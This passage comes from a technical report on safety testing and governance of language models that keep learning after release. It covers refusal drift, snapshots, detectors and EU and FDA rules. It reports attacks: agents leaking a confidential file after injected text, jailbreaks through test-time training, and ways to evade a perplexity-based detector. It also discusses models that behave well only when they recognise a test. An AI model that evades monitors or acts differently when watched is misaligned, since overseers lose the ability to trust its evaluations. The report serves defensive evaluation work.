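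Chu cites simulations by Lam and colleagues for the claim that behaviour diverges significantly after about 1,000 interactions, and advises readers to treat the number as an order of magnitude. The cited work, *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), is a conceptual paper about agents that rewrite stored notes. Its main text contains no such simulation and no figure of 1,000 interactions. It does contain a theorem, which assumes that each rewriting adds at most a fixed error, so the maximum total error grows in proportion to the number of rewritings. Lam and colleagues leave the measurement to future experiments.

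The other figure can be traced to *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), which reports that a stability index fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions over the first 100, and that detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions. The index combines 12 measures, including answer consistency and tool choice, and all the results come from 847 simulated workflows. Rath sets the drift threshold at 0.75 in the method and 0.85 in the results, so the median depends on which definition applies. The claim that tests of under 50 turns catch only a quarter of eventual drift comes from the same simulations. Rath also states that this drift happens "without parameter updates", so it would belong to the long-context effect even if it were confirmed in real agents.

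### Cost, coverage and test recognition

The test is expensive, but not out of proportion to other long evaluations. Eighty-five episodes of 128K tokens come to about 11 million tokens, and the evaluator has to run them once with updates on and once with updates off. The reset arm branches from the run with updates on, so it needs no third pass. Probes of 800 tokens, at three marks in three arms, add about 12 million. Testing one kind of text therefore takes about 34 million tokens, less than two of the longest Vending-Bench runs, and testing all four takes about 140 million. In a simpler test, Hadeliya and colleagues did not run GPT-5 on harmless tasks with more than 10K tokens of padding, partly because of the cost.

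An evaluator with a smaller budget can start with a pilot of about 20 episodes, which is enough to detect a rise from 2% to 10% under the same assumptions. If the pilot finds a large effect, the operator already knows there is a problem, but a smaller rise is still possible if it finds none.

No amount of testing can cover every history. Even if all 85 episodes passed, up to about 3.5% of similar episodes could still go wrong, at 95% confidence, and the result wouldn't apply to different kinds of text. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in its own case, writing that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and it pairs testing with monitoring. This limits what an evaluator can claim, but an evaluator can still use the test to reject a model that drifts on ordinary work. A report of the results should state which texts, how many updates and which update settings the test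 covered.

A model might also recognise the test and behave better than usual, for example when a request for bomb-making instructions appears in the middle of a spreadsheet task. The measured drift would still be right if recognition lowered the harmful rate equally in every arm, but the effect may differ between arms. A fresh start with a single harmful question probably looks most like a test, and updates might change how readily the model recognises one. Forked copies help a little, because each copy sees at most one probe and the model can't learn the pattern.

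Making probes harder to distinguish from ordinary work would also help. A real model may recognise some tests and miss others, so more natural probes improve the chance of catching one that behaves well only when it knows it is being tested. In an episode about customer records, for example, a colleague could ask the agent to send the records to a private address. The evaluator could build such requests from logs of real work and check whether the model's reasoning mentions a test. Chu argues that no test before release can detect a model that behaves well whenever it is tested, which is true by definition.

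## Saving and testing the model's state after an episode

To test a model as a long task left it, an evaluator needs a snapshot, a saved copy of everything the model carries forward at that moment. If the snapshot is incomplete, the restored model may answer differently from the one that did the task, and the evaluator could mistake the difference for drift.

### What a snapshot must hold

| Saved item | What goes wrong without it |
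|---|---|
| Fast weights | The model runs in its starting state $W_0$ |
| Momentum and higher-precision copies of the fast weights | The next update differs from the original one |
| Tokens waiting for the next update | The next update comes late and trains on different text |
| Attention cache | The model loses the text in its window |
| Recurrent state, such as a Gated DeltaNet memory | The model loses older text it had compressed |
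| Random seed and sampling settings | The model may write a different answer from the same state |
| Files, running programs and tool sessions | The agent acts in a different environment |

The evaluator also needs the exact slow weights and update rule, because the saved fast weights only work in the network that produced them. Published state sizes can understate how much the evaluator must save. Cai and colleagues, for example, count only the fast weights in their model's state size.

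If an operator saves only the fast weights, a restored model that uses momentum, as Titans does, will make its next updates incorrectly. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9 and no forgetting, the steps that the lost momentum would have produced add up to nine times the last step. The restored model also loses its recent text. If a user said 3,000 tokens ago that customer records must stay inside the company, the model can't access that rule and may break it, even if the updates did no harm.

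The easiest time to save the model is just after an update. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* describes a 2026 design that passes only the fast weights and momentum from one chunk of text to the next and doesn't store the states in between. A snapshot taken between updates has to include the unfinished batch. For example, after 1,500 tokens, TTT-E2E has made one update and has 476 tokens left over for the next.

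Existing tools save part of an agent's surroundings, such as its conversation, files or running programs, but the operator still has to save the model's own state. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examined 12 systems for saving and restoring agents. One group, which includes LangGraph and CrewAI, saves the conversation and workflow but not the workspace or running programs. When LangGraph resumes from an earlier point, it repeats the later steps, including tool calls, so an evaluator should replace real email and payment services with simulated ones. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that saves the workspace at every step, but only the files at paths it tracks. *DeltaBox* (Xu, 2026) presents a system that saves files and program memory together and restores them in 1.86 milliseconds on average.

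An agent's sandbox can need up to 28 GB of memory at its busiest, according to *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), so it is better to save it while the agent is waiting for the model. A good time to save both the sandbox and the model's state is after the model has written a tool call and before the tool starts.

The evaluator can check a snapshot by restoring it and continuing the episode past at least two updates, always picking the most probable token and feeding in the same tool results. The resulting text and weights should match those of the original run.

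### The transplant test

The transplant test shows whether a change in refusals comes from the weights, the context or both. The evaluator puts the saved fast weights into a model with an empty context and gives the saved context to a model with its starting weights. The stress test already covers the other two combinations, a fresh start and the full state late in an episode. Suppose the model refuses harmful requests at these invented rates:

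| | Empty context | Saved context |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights $W_0$ | 98% | 94% |
| Saved fast weights $W_i$ | 95% | 79% |

Changing only the weights lowers the refusal rate by 3 points, and changing only the context lowers it by 4. If these effects simply added up, the model would refuse 91% of requests with both changes. It refuses 79%, so another 12 points are lost only when the changed weights and the saved context occur together:

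$$79 - 95 - 94 + 98 = -12$$

The change would come entirely from the weights if both rates in the top row were 98% and both in the bottom row were 80%, and entirely from the context if both rates in the left column were 98% and both in the right column were 80%.

Part of the 12 points is due to the percentage scale, on which a rate near 98% has little room to move. If the effects add in log-odds instead, the expected rate is 86%, which leaves 7 points unexplained. With 500 independent probes in each cell, the 95% margin of error on the 12 points is about 5 points either way. Probes from a single episode also can't show how other episodes would turn out.

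The evaluator can give the saved context to $W_0$ by copying the attention cache, as in the stress test's reset arm, or by feeding in the text again, as in its updates-off arm. In the 24-block TTT-E2E model, the two caches would differ only in the last five blocks, because updates change nothing before the MLP in block 19.

No one appears to have published this test for refusals in a model that updates as it reads. The closest design uses models with fixed weights. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave agents built on seven open models text that named an attacker's address, then deleted that text from the transcript. Each model then made its final decision twice from identical new tokens, once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript.

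The agents sent a confidential file to the attacker in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache, and never with the rebuilt cache. The effect also disappeared when the experimenters replaced the attacker's words with the same number of neutral tokens, so the length of the cache did not cause it. Three of the seven models never sent the file. An evaluator who resets the fast weights but keeps an old cache may therefore still see effects of text that is no longer in the transcript.

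*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* compares placing attacker-chosen examples in a model's context with updating its weights on such examples for each request. When seven models saw five harmful examples in their context, the average ASR@10 was 10.9%. When they took five LoRA steps on such examples instead, it was 94.9%. The same kind of text can have a much larger effect through the weights than through the context. The experimenters did not report a condition with examples in both places, so the comparison cannot show whether the two effects reinforce each other.

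A transplant can also combine weights and a context that never occur together in use. TTT-E2E resets its weights for each new input, so it would never normally run $W_i$ with an empty context, and the model may answer badly just because of this mismatch. Testing it on ordinary questions helps to detect this. If a system keeps its weights between sessions, the next user gets this same combination, so its refusal rate matters directly.

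### Behaviour probes and perplexity

Evaluators can measure a restored model in four ways:

| Measurement | What it takes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour probes | Hundreds of answers and a judge | Requests outside the test set |
| Change in perplexity | Scoring a fixed set of texts before and after | Changes in a few requests |
| Distance between weights | Comparing two sets of numbers | Small changes with large effects |
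| Internal features | Activations on harmful and harmless prompts | Damage elsewhere in the network |

Of these, only probes measure refusals directly. A snapshot lets the evaluator test the same state as often as necessary and retest it later with better questions or a better judge.

Perplexity is cheaper because the model doesn't have to write anything. Antonelli and colleagues built a detector that compares a model before and after an update, using 100 private pairs of a harmful question $q_i$ and the opening of a compliant answer $t_i$. For each pair, it calculates how far the update lowered the perplexity of that opening, then divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops:

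$$D_i = \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{before}}(t_i \mid q_i) - \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{after}}(t_i \mid q_i), \qquad d = \frac{\bar D}{s_D}$$

This effect size is Cohen's $d$. An average drop of 30 with a standard deviation of 40 gives a $d$ of 0.75. The operator flags the update if $d$ exceeds a threshold set for that model. The thresholds were 0.56 for Llama3 8B, 0.66 for Gemma 7B, 0.77 for Qwen3 8B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, so at 0.75 the operator would flag an update to either of the first two models but not to the others.

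The experimenters tested the detector on five-step LoRA updates. The harmful updates used examples from two sets of harmful requests, and the benign ones used ordinary instructions or mathematics problems. The experimenters set the thresholds on half of the updates and tested the detector on the other half, where it flagged every harmful update in all four models and wrongly flagged at most 2% of the benign ones.

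The test was fairly small and easy. With about 49 harmful updates per model, a true miss rate of up to 6% could have produced a perfect score. The attacks also trained the models on compliant openings much like those the detector scores. Antonelli and colleagues warn that an attacker who guesses the private set, or who trains the model to avoid such a shift on similar public examples, could probably evade detection. They did not test gradual drift from harmless text, which may look quite different.

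A large change in a few requests can also escape notice. Suppose the perplexity of five of the 100 openings drops by 100 and the rest don't change. The average drop is 5 and the standard deviation is about 22, so $d$ is only 0.23, well below all four thresholds. The five requests would stand out in the individual values of $D_i$.

The detector needs only the weights before and after the update, so an operator can run it without reading the user's text. For a snapshot, the evaluator should score compliant openings in an empty context, or the saved text will also affect the result. Lower perplexity on these openings is only a warning, because the model may still refuse.

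### Weight distance and internal features

Calculating the distance between $W_i$ and $W_0$ takes almost no compute, but behaviour can change a lot even when the distance is small, as in the two-weight example. The distance is more useful for checking the procedure, since it should be exactly zero after a reset.

More detailed measures of the weight change can fail too. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful examples, then restored refusals in some of them by removing the two largest components of the weight change. They also built a detector that used the sizes of the components to predict when this repair would fail, but it missed most of the failures on Llama-3.1-8B.

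Features inside the network might show damage before the model's answers change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that if researchers had identified the 50 features behind refusal, an operator could check them after every batch of updates instead of testing a large number of prompts. It acknowledges that mature tools for tracking features as a model learns do not yet exist.

One feature that researchers can already measure is the refusal direction. It is the difference between a layer's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts:

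$$r = \bar a_{\text{harmful}} - \bar a_{\text{harmless}}$$

Cosine similarity compares the refusal direction before and after an update, and a value of 1 means it has not turned. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Anchoring Refusal Direction* while fine-tuning versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 on ordinary reasoning and dialogue data. The direction turned in all three models, most sharply during the first of ten passes over the data. A training penalty that limited the turning also reduced the loss of safety, which suggests the two are connected.

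How well a model preserves its refusal direction does not predict its behavior reliably enough to replace a refusal test. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn. Adding examples of refusals and helpful answers lowered Mistral's attack success rate to 51.1 points below its starting value on average, though the model also refused many more harmless requests. Training it to match the original model's outputs preserved the refusal direction better but lowered the rate by only 5.4 points, so an evaluator who measured only the direction would have worried more about the model that gave fewer harmful answers.

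After Llama was trained on the examples, most of its refusals persisted even when the experimenters removed the model's own refusal direction from its activations, so something else in the network was producing many of them.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that separates harmful from harmless prompts using a model's activations, on six safe models. After training on 100 harmful examples, the models almost never refused, but the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones 75–99.5% of the time. Three of the models had separated the prompts almost as well before any safety training, so this ability is weak evidence of whether a model will refuse.

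But the probe's scores had shifted. With its original cut-off, the probe classified at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 measurements, and accuracy fell as the scores moved further. An evaluator should therefore keep the old cut-off and record both how far the scores move and whether the two groups remain separate.

*RefusalGuard* distinguishes two changes that can look the same in a single measurement. Harmful prompts may move away from an unchanged refusal region, or the region itself may change. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to measure new activations against the old refusal direction and then recalculate it.

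Some evidence suggests that refusal features can survive many weight updates. In three models trained with the method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), seven or eight directions found at different stages of training were still more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones at the end. Four to six of these directions could each make the model refuse over 20% of harmless prompts when added to its activations. This training was designed to strengthen refusals, so ordinary models may retain these features less well.

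All this evidence comes from fine-tuning, not from updates made while reading. The choice of layer would matter even more in TTT-E2E, which changes only the last quarter of its blocks. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the direction at layer 12 in Llama and at layer 16, the middle layer, in Mistral. In TTT-E2E, layers at such depths would give identical activations for the same prompt after any number of updates, so an evaluator who measured them would find no drift even if the model's refusals had changed greatly.

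If there are too many snapshots to probe them all, the evaluator can use measurements that take fewer resources to choose the most suspicious ones. The evaluator still needs to probe a random sample of the rest, because each of these measurements can miss a harmful state.

### Storage

If a model has 300 million fast weights stored at 2 bytes each, one copy takes 600 MB. Adding a higher-precision copy and a momentum value for each weight, at 4 bytes each, would bring the total to 3 GB. Saving three snapshots in each of 85 stress-test episodes would take 153 GB for the fast weights alone, or 765 GB with the higher-precision copies and momentum values. This is manageable for an evaluation, but an operator who saved the fast weights once per episode, for a million episodes a day, would add 600 TB of data daily.

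The attention cache can be larger than the fast weights. The 88 million fast weights in the 760-million-parameter TTT-E2E model take 176 MB at 2 bytes each. The cache for an 8K-token window takes about 1.2 GB, assuming a width of 1,536 and full-size keys and values in all 24 layers.

If the fast weights reset for every episode, the operator can save the episode's text instead of the weights and recompute the state when necessary. At 4 bytes per token, a 128K-token episode takes about 0.5 MB, over 1,000 times less than the 600 MB copy. Recomputing means processing the whole episode again, and small numerical differences between machines could grow over many updates. The operator can check for this by occasionally saving a full copy and comparing it with the recomputed state.

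### User text in the weights

A snapshot can keep information that a user expects to disappear. *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* (2026) describes a system that resets its fast weights when a conversation ends, which discards what it learned from that conversation. If the operator saves the weights before the reset, the information remains in the snapshot and could stay there even after the operator deletes the transcript.

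Tandon and colleagues describe TTT-E2E's updates as compression that leaves out details, and the model's poor recall supports this. But poor recall does not make a snapshot anonymous. In Song and colleagues' experiment with invented codes, the model could not repeat a code after one update, yet its loss on the sentence containing the code fell by about 1 nat. Someone with the weights from before and after the updates might be able to test whether a particular sentence was in the user's text by comparing its loss under each. Many later updates could weaken this signal.

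The rest of the snapshot may reveal more. Waiting tokens are the user's own text, the attention cache holds a detailed representation of recent text, and the agent's files may contain whole documents. A complete snapshot therefore needs access limits at least as strict as the transcript's and a deletion date no later than the transcript's.

An operator who gives outside evaluators a real snapshot also gives them private data, which makes independent testing harder. The evaluators could work on the operator's machines or use episodes made from invented documents, though invented text may not cause the same drift as real text.

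Deleting a user's data is simple if the weights reset after each episode, because the operator can delete that user's snapshots. If the weights persist, every later state may contain some effect of the user's text. To remove that effect, the operator would have to return to an earlier snapshot and repeat all the later updates without the text.

### When the final state is too late

A snapshot from the end of an episode can miss harm that occurred earlier. Suppose a model fulfils 2% of harmful requests at the start, 15% after 40 updates and 3% after 128, because later text has reversed most of the change. The final snapshot looks almost normal, although the model was much less safe during part of the task. If it sent out private records during that time, the final weights might contain no sign of it.

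Regular snapshots reduce this gap. Saving the fast weights after every eight updates in a 128-update episode produces 16 copies, which take up 9.6 GB under the earlier assumptions. An operator could also save the state before each action that is hard to undo, such as sending a message or deleting a file. The operator has to keep the action log with the snapshots, since a saved state shows what the model might do next but not what it has already done.

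Whether the weights are reset after a task determines what a final snapshot can predict. In TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT, the next task starts from $W_0$, so the snapshot describes only the end of a finished task. It can help explain an incident or estimate the risk in similar episodes, but the next user won't be using those weights. With per-request training, the system discards the adapted weights after answering, so the operator has to save them before then. If the weights carry over to the next session, testing the final snapshot can reveal a problem before anyone else uses the model.

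## Proposals for re-testing and limiting models that change after release

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that safety evaluations expire if a model keeps its weight changes from one user to the next. It gives the example of an imagined coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so six months later the test report describes a version that nobody is using.

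The essay sketches three ways this could go wrong. CodeBot could learn exploitation techniques from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It could learn to give way when users object to a refusal, because many of those users turn out to be legitimate. It could also learn to recognise the style of a test and behave more cautiously during tests than in ordinary work. All three scenarios are hypothetical, and the essay offers no measurements.

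The scenario about refusals has the most support because ordinary instructions weakened refusals in both the majority-vote experiments and fine-tuning. But it assumes that the system learns from users' satisfaction, as Cursor's Composer does. A model that trains only on next-token loss isn't rewarded for pleasing users, although it could still learn to give in to them from conversations in which the assistant does so.

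Test results stay valid over time when a model's updates are discarded at a reset. TTT-E2E starts every episode from the same $W_0$ and follows the same update rule, so a result for 128 updates on source code is as valid in the sixth month as in the first, unless the developer changes the starting weights or the rule. The test may still be too short or use the wrong text. When changes persist, even a perfect test covers only the weights the model had on the day it was tested.

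The initiative proposes limiting drift, logging updates, separating stable parts from changing ones, and making certification ongoing. It acknowledges that none of these remedies is fully developed.

### Limits on drift

A drift limit would keep a deployed model within some measurable distance of its tested state and require a new evaluation if it moved further. The initiative does not say which measure to use. Luo and colleagues found that weight distance is a poor guide to harm, and the certified boxes of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues so far work only for very small networks.

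Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, define a limit through behaviour. They use a score called VISAGE, taken from earlier work, which measures how well a model's refusals survive random changes to its weights:

$$V(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{d,\alpha}\,[\,100\% - S(\theta + \alpha d)\,], \qquad V(\theta_0) - V(\theta_t) \le \delta \ \text{ for every } t$$

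Here $\theta_0$ is the safety-trained model and $\theta_t$ is the model after learning its $t$-th task. $S$ is the attack success rate after the weights move a random distance $\alpha$ in a random direction $d$, and $\delta$ is the largest fall in the score that the operator will accept. If a model fulfils 10% of harmful requests after half of the random changes and 90% after the other half, it scores 50%.

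Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless instructions, which they selected by the size of each example's gradient or at random:

| Model and training examples | VISAGE score | Fall in score | ASR on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 78.5 | – | 2.1% |
| Gradients nearest the median | 65.5 | 13.0 | 5.8% |
| Random | 57.0 | 21.5 | 12.7% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 29.7 | 18.4% |
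| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 67.7 | – | 3.2% |
| Gradients nearest the median | 59.3 | 8.4 | 4.9% |
| Random | 52.8 | 14.9 | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 48.9 | 18.8 | 15.1% |

Within each model, larger falls in the score went with more harmful answers. But the same limit would not suit both models. With $\delta$ at 20 points, an operator would accept the Llama model that fulfilled 15.1% of harmful requests and reject the Qwen model that fulfilled 12.7%.

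The ordinary ASR also ranks the versions of each model in the same order as VISAGE, and it takes far less work to measure. Bach and colleagues average over 100 random directions, so with ten distances in each direction and 100 harmful requests, one VISAGE score would take 100,000 answers. The extra work could still be worthwhile, because earlier research found that models can suddenly stop refusing once their weights cross a boundary, and a low score may show that a model is close to that boundary. But an average over random directions could miss a model that fails only when its weights move in the direction of a particular update, like the fragile models of Bakman and colleagues.

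Bach and colleagues filtered the training data instead of enforcing the limit, partly because of this cost and partly because training cannot optimise the score directly. They kept the 20% of examples whose gradients were closest to the median. They then trained three models on four datasets in turn and averaged the ASR over the four stages. The average fell from 36.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 10.2% with the filter in Qwen2.5-7B, from 44.2% to 18.3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.6% to 6.0% in Qwen3-4B. Random selection gave 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8%, so training on less data explains only part of the improvement. Limiting the size of each gradient lowered the average for Qwen2.5-7B only to 31.2%.

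These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, and the filter might work poorly for test-time training. In Titans, for example, a similar filter would discard much of the surprising text that the memory is meant to store.

For models that reset, a simpler limit would be to cap the number of updates. If evaluators have tested the model up to 128 updates on the relevant kind of work, the operator would reset it or pause further updates after the 128th. The operator would not need to measure drift, but a reset erases whatever the model's fast weights had retained from the task.

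### Logs of updates

A log of what a model learned helps most after something goes wrong. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that harm could come from the original training, from learning during use, or from the two together. With a full log, an investigator can replay the episode and compare the state that gave the harmful answer with the starting state. Replaying it with parts of the text left out may also show which part caused the change. This is practical for a single episode, but hardly for Composer, because it learns from so much text.

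A log is much less useful as a warning, because the ordinary instructions that weakened refusals in the majority-vote experiments would have looked harmless to anyone who read them. An operator therefore has to record test results at intervals alongside the text. The log also holds users' data, so requiring operators to keep it for years would conflict with users' requests for deletion.

### Stable and changing parts

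Under the third proposal, developers would put safety behaviour in components that stay fixed and let other components learn. TTT-E2E's static MLPs are a partial example, though nobody has tested whether they protect refusals. A fixed component can still fail if its input changes.

The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a research body whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives a hypothetical hospital example of how updating one AI system can affect another in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). One system estimates each patient's surgical risk. Two others use that estimate, one to suggest anaesthetic doses and the other to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first supplier then retrains its system, which becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives risk scores with a different distribution from those its own supplier tested it on, so it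 may miss patients whose condition is getting worse, even though the ward system itself hasn't changed.

The same can happen inside a network when a frozen layer follows one that changes. If the frozen layers come first, as in TTT-E2E, the later layers can override them. It is easier to test a fixed check outside the model, such as a separate classifier that reads each answer or a rule that blocks email to outside addresses. The email rule works however the weights change. The classifier is less secure, because a changed model might phrase harmful answers in ways that the classifier's testers never tried.

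### Certification and tests that become training data

The fourth proposal is to replace a single approval with continuous monitoring that lets regulators see the model's behaviour in real time. According to the proposal, the main difficulty is that a model may learn from the tests how to pass them without becoming safer.

An operator can keep a model from learning from its tests by running them on forked copies, as in the stress test, but outside evaluators who use an ordinary account can't do this. They could ask the operator to exclude their conversations from training, but that would reveal which conversations are tests, and a dishonest operator could send those to a safer model. Evaluators who receive a copy of the weights avoid both problems, provided they can check that it is the model in use. A smaller risk would remain that the model learns published test questions because users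 paste them into their own conversations, so evaluators would need some questions that they never publish.

### Learning systems in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains rules for systems that continue to learn, but they apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. *Article 15* in the European Commission's online edition requires these systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers of systems that continue to learn must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This could cover a model that trains on its own biased text, but it does not mention models that gradually stop refusing harmful requests because of harmless text from users. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret robustness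 as resilience against disruptions to performance and find legal shortcomings in the article.

*Article 43*, also in the European Commission's edition, requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Changes in a learning system do not count as one if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, in the same edition, explains the rule and adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes. The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which is broad enough to include updates that last for only one episode.

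A provider cannot list the weight changes that unknown future text will cause, but it could specify the update rule, the kinds of text, the maximum number of updates and the permitted change in error rates, then test the system across that range. It is unclear whether this would qualify for the exception. CERRE reads the exception as covering only changes that stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. It also notes that providers choose the scope of that assessment, and a broader scope means fewer new assessments later. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

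The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the sections of the Act that contain the high-risk requirements, including Article 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation did not change Article 43's paragraph on learning systems. The postponement does not name the section containing Article 43, but there is little to assess under that article until the requirements apply.

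These rules usually don't cover a general assistant. CERRE points out that such a system has no initial conformity assessment, so there is no tested baseline to compare a modification against.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models partly covers this gap. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models with systemic risk, and signatories accept that risk assessment should consider the system architecture and the computing resources available when the model runs. An update rule that operates during use is reasonably part of the architecture, so a signatory that plans to enable updates should test the model with them enabled. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the code requires developers to run lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life and to repeat the full risk assessment before updating the Model Report. This works well for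 distinct versions but is harder to apply to a model that changes with every conversation, because the developer has to decide when the changes add up to an update.

### Planned changes to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical devices that use AI before the changes are made. Its final guidance on this is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer with an approved plan can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

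StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists three parts of a predetermined change control plan (PCCP): a description of the changes, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact. Changes outside the plan still need FDA review. The FDA allows the others because it has already reviewed them as part of the plan, according to an earlier version of the guidance quoted in Healthcare IT News' *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance*.

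This approach would suit a service like Composer. A plan could name the permitted training data, limit how much refusal behavior the model may lose, and require the operator to keep the old checkpoint whenever a new one fails. This would mainly add a refusal test and an outside review of the thresholds to Cursor's existing tests.

This approach suits TTT-E2E less well, because nobody can run a test suite between one batch of 1,024 tokens and the next. The manufacturer would have to test long episodes before release and keep the model within the tested range. Medical software also has a narrower use than a general assistant. A manufacturer can check a retrained fracture detector against a fixed set of X-rays, but no fixed set of prompts covers everything people ask a chatbot.

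### What would set off a new evaluation

AI developers could write similar triggers into their own safety frameworks. The usual kinds of trigger work very differently for the two kinds of update:

| Trigger | Updates that reset | Updates that persist |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a new version | Never, until the developer changes $W_0$ or the rule | Only if the operator counts some updates as releases |
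| Fixed interval | Repeats a test that is still valid | Misses changes between tests |
| Added training compute | Practically never | Only after a great deal of use |
| Change in refusals | Only if someone tests late in an episode | Yes, if the operator keeps testing |

Compute is the weakest trigger for re-testing. The largest TTT-E2E model trained on 164 billion tokens. If a framework required a new evaluation after a 50% increase in training tokens, the model would have to process about 640,000 episodes of 128K tokens, and it resets after each one. But in experiments on ordinary fine-tuning, 100 examples were enough to remove most of a model's refusals. An opinion piece in Mint (2026) raises a related concern that small models could become much more capable through continual training while staying below any regulatory threshold based on size or compute.

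When weight updates are discarded after each episode, developers could mostly extend their existing rules by requiring tests with updating turned on, over episodes as long as those they allow in use. Updates that persist need a new kind of rule, because the operator has to decide how much learning a test result covers. Stating that limit as a number of updates and the types of text the model may learn from would be more informative than setting an expiry date, since a model in a busy service may change more in a day than one in a quiet service does in a year.

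### Responsibility for a change that users cause

It is unclear who should be responsible for the result when a customer's own documents change a model. In the Mint piece, a partner at the law firm Trilegal proposes making deployers strictly liable for any harm, whatever precautions they took. Developers would have to build guardrails that survive continual training, but their liability would end there, much as an electricity company's responsibility ends at the meter.

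One weakness of the comparison is that a household chooses its own wiring, whereas the developer of a learning model usually chooses the update rule, the step size and which weights can change. A law firm that uses such a model controls only the text it gives the model, and may be unable to test how that text affects refusals. Holding the firm strictly liable would make it more careful about which model it buys, but would give the developer less reason to fix an update rule that slowly erodes refusals.

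Under EU law, by contrast, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The Digital Omnibus also requires the original provider to share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The law does not settle whether a customer "modifies" a system just by using it if the developer designed it to learn from use.
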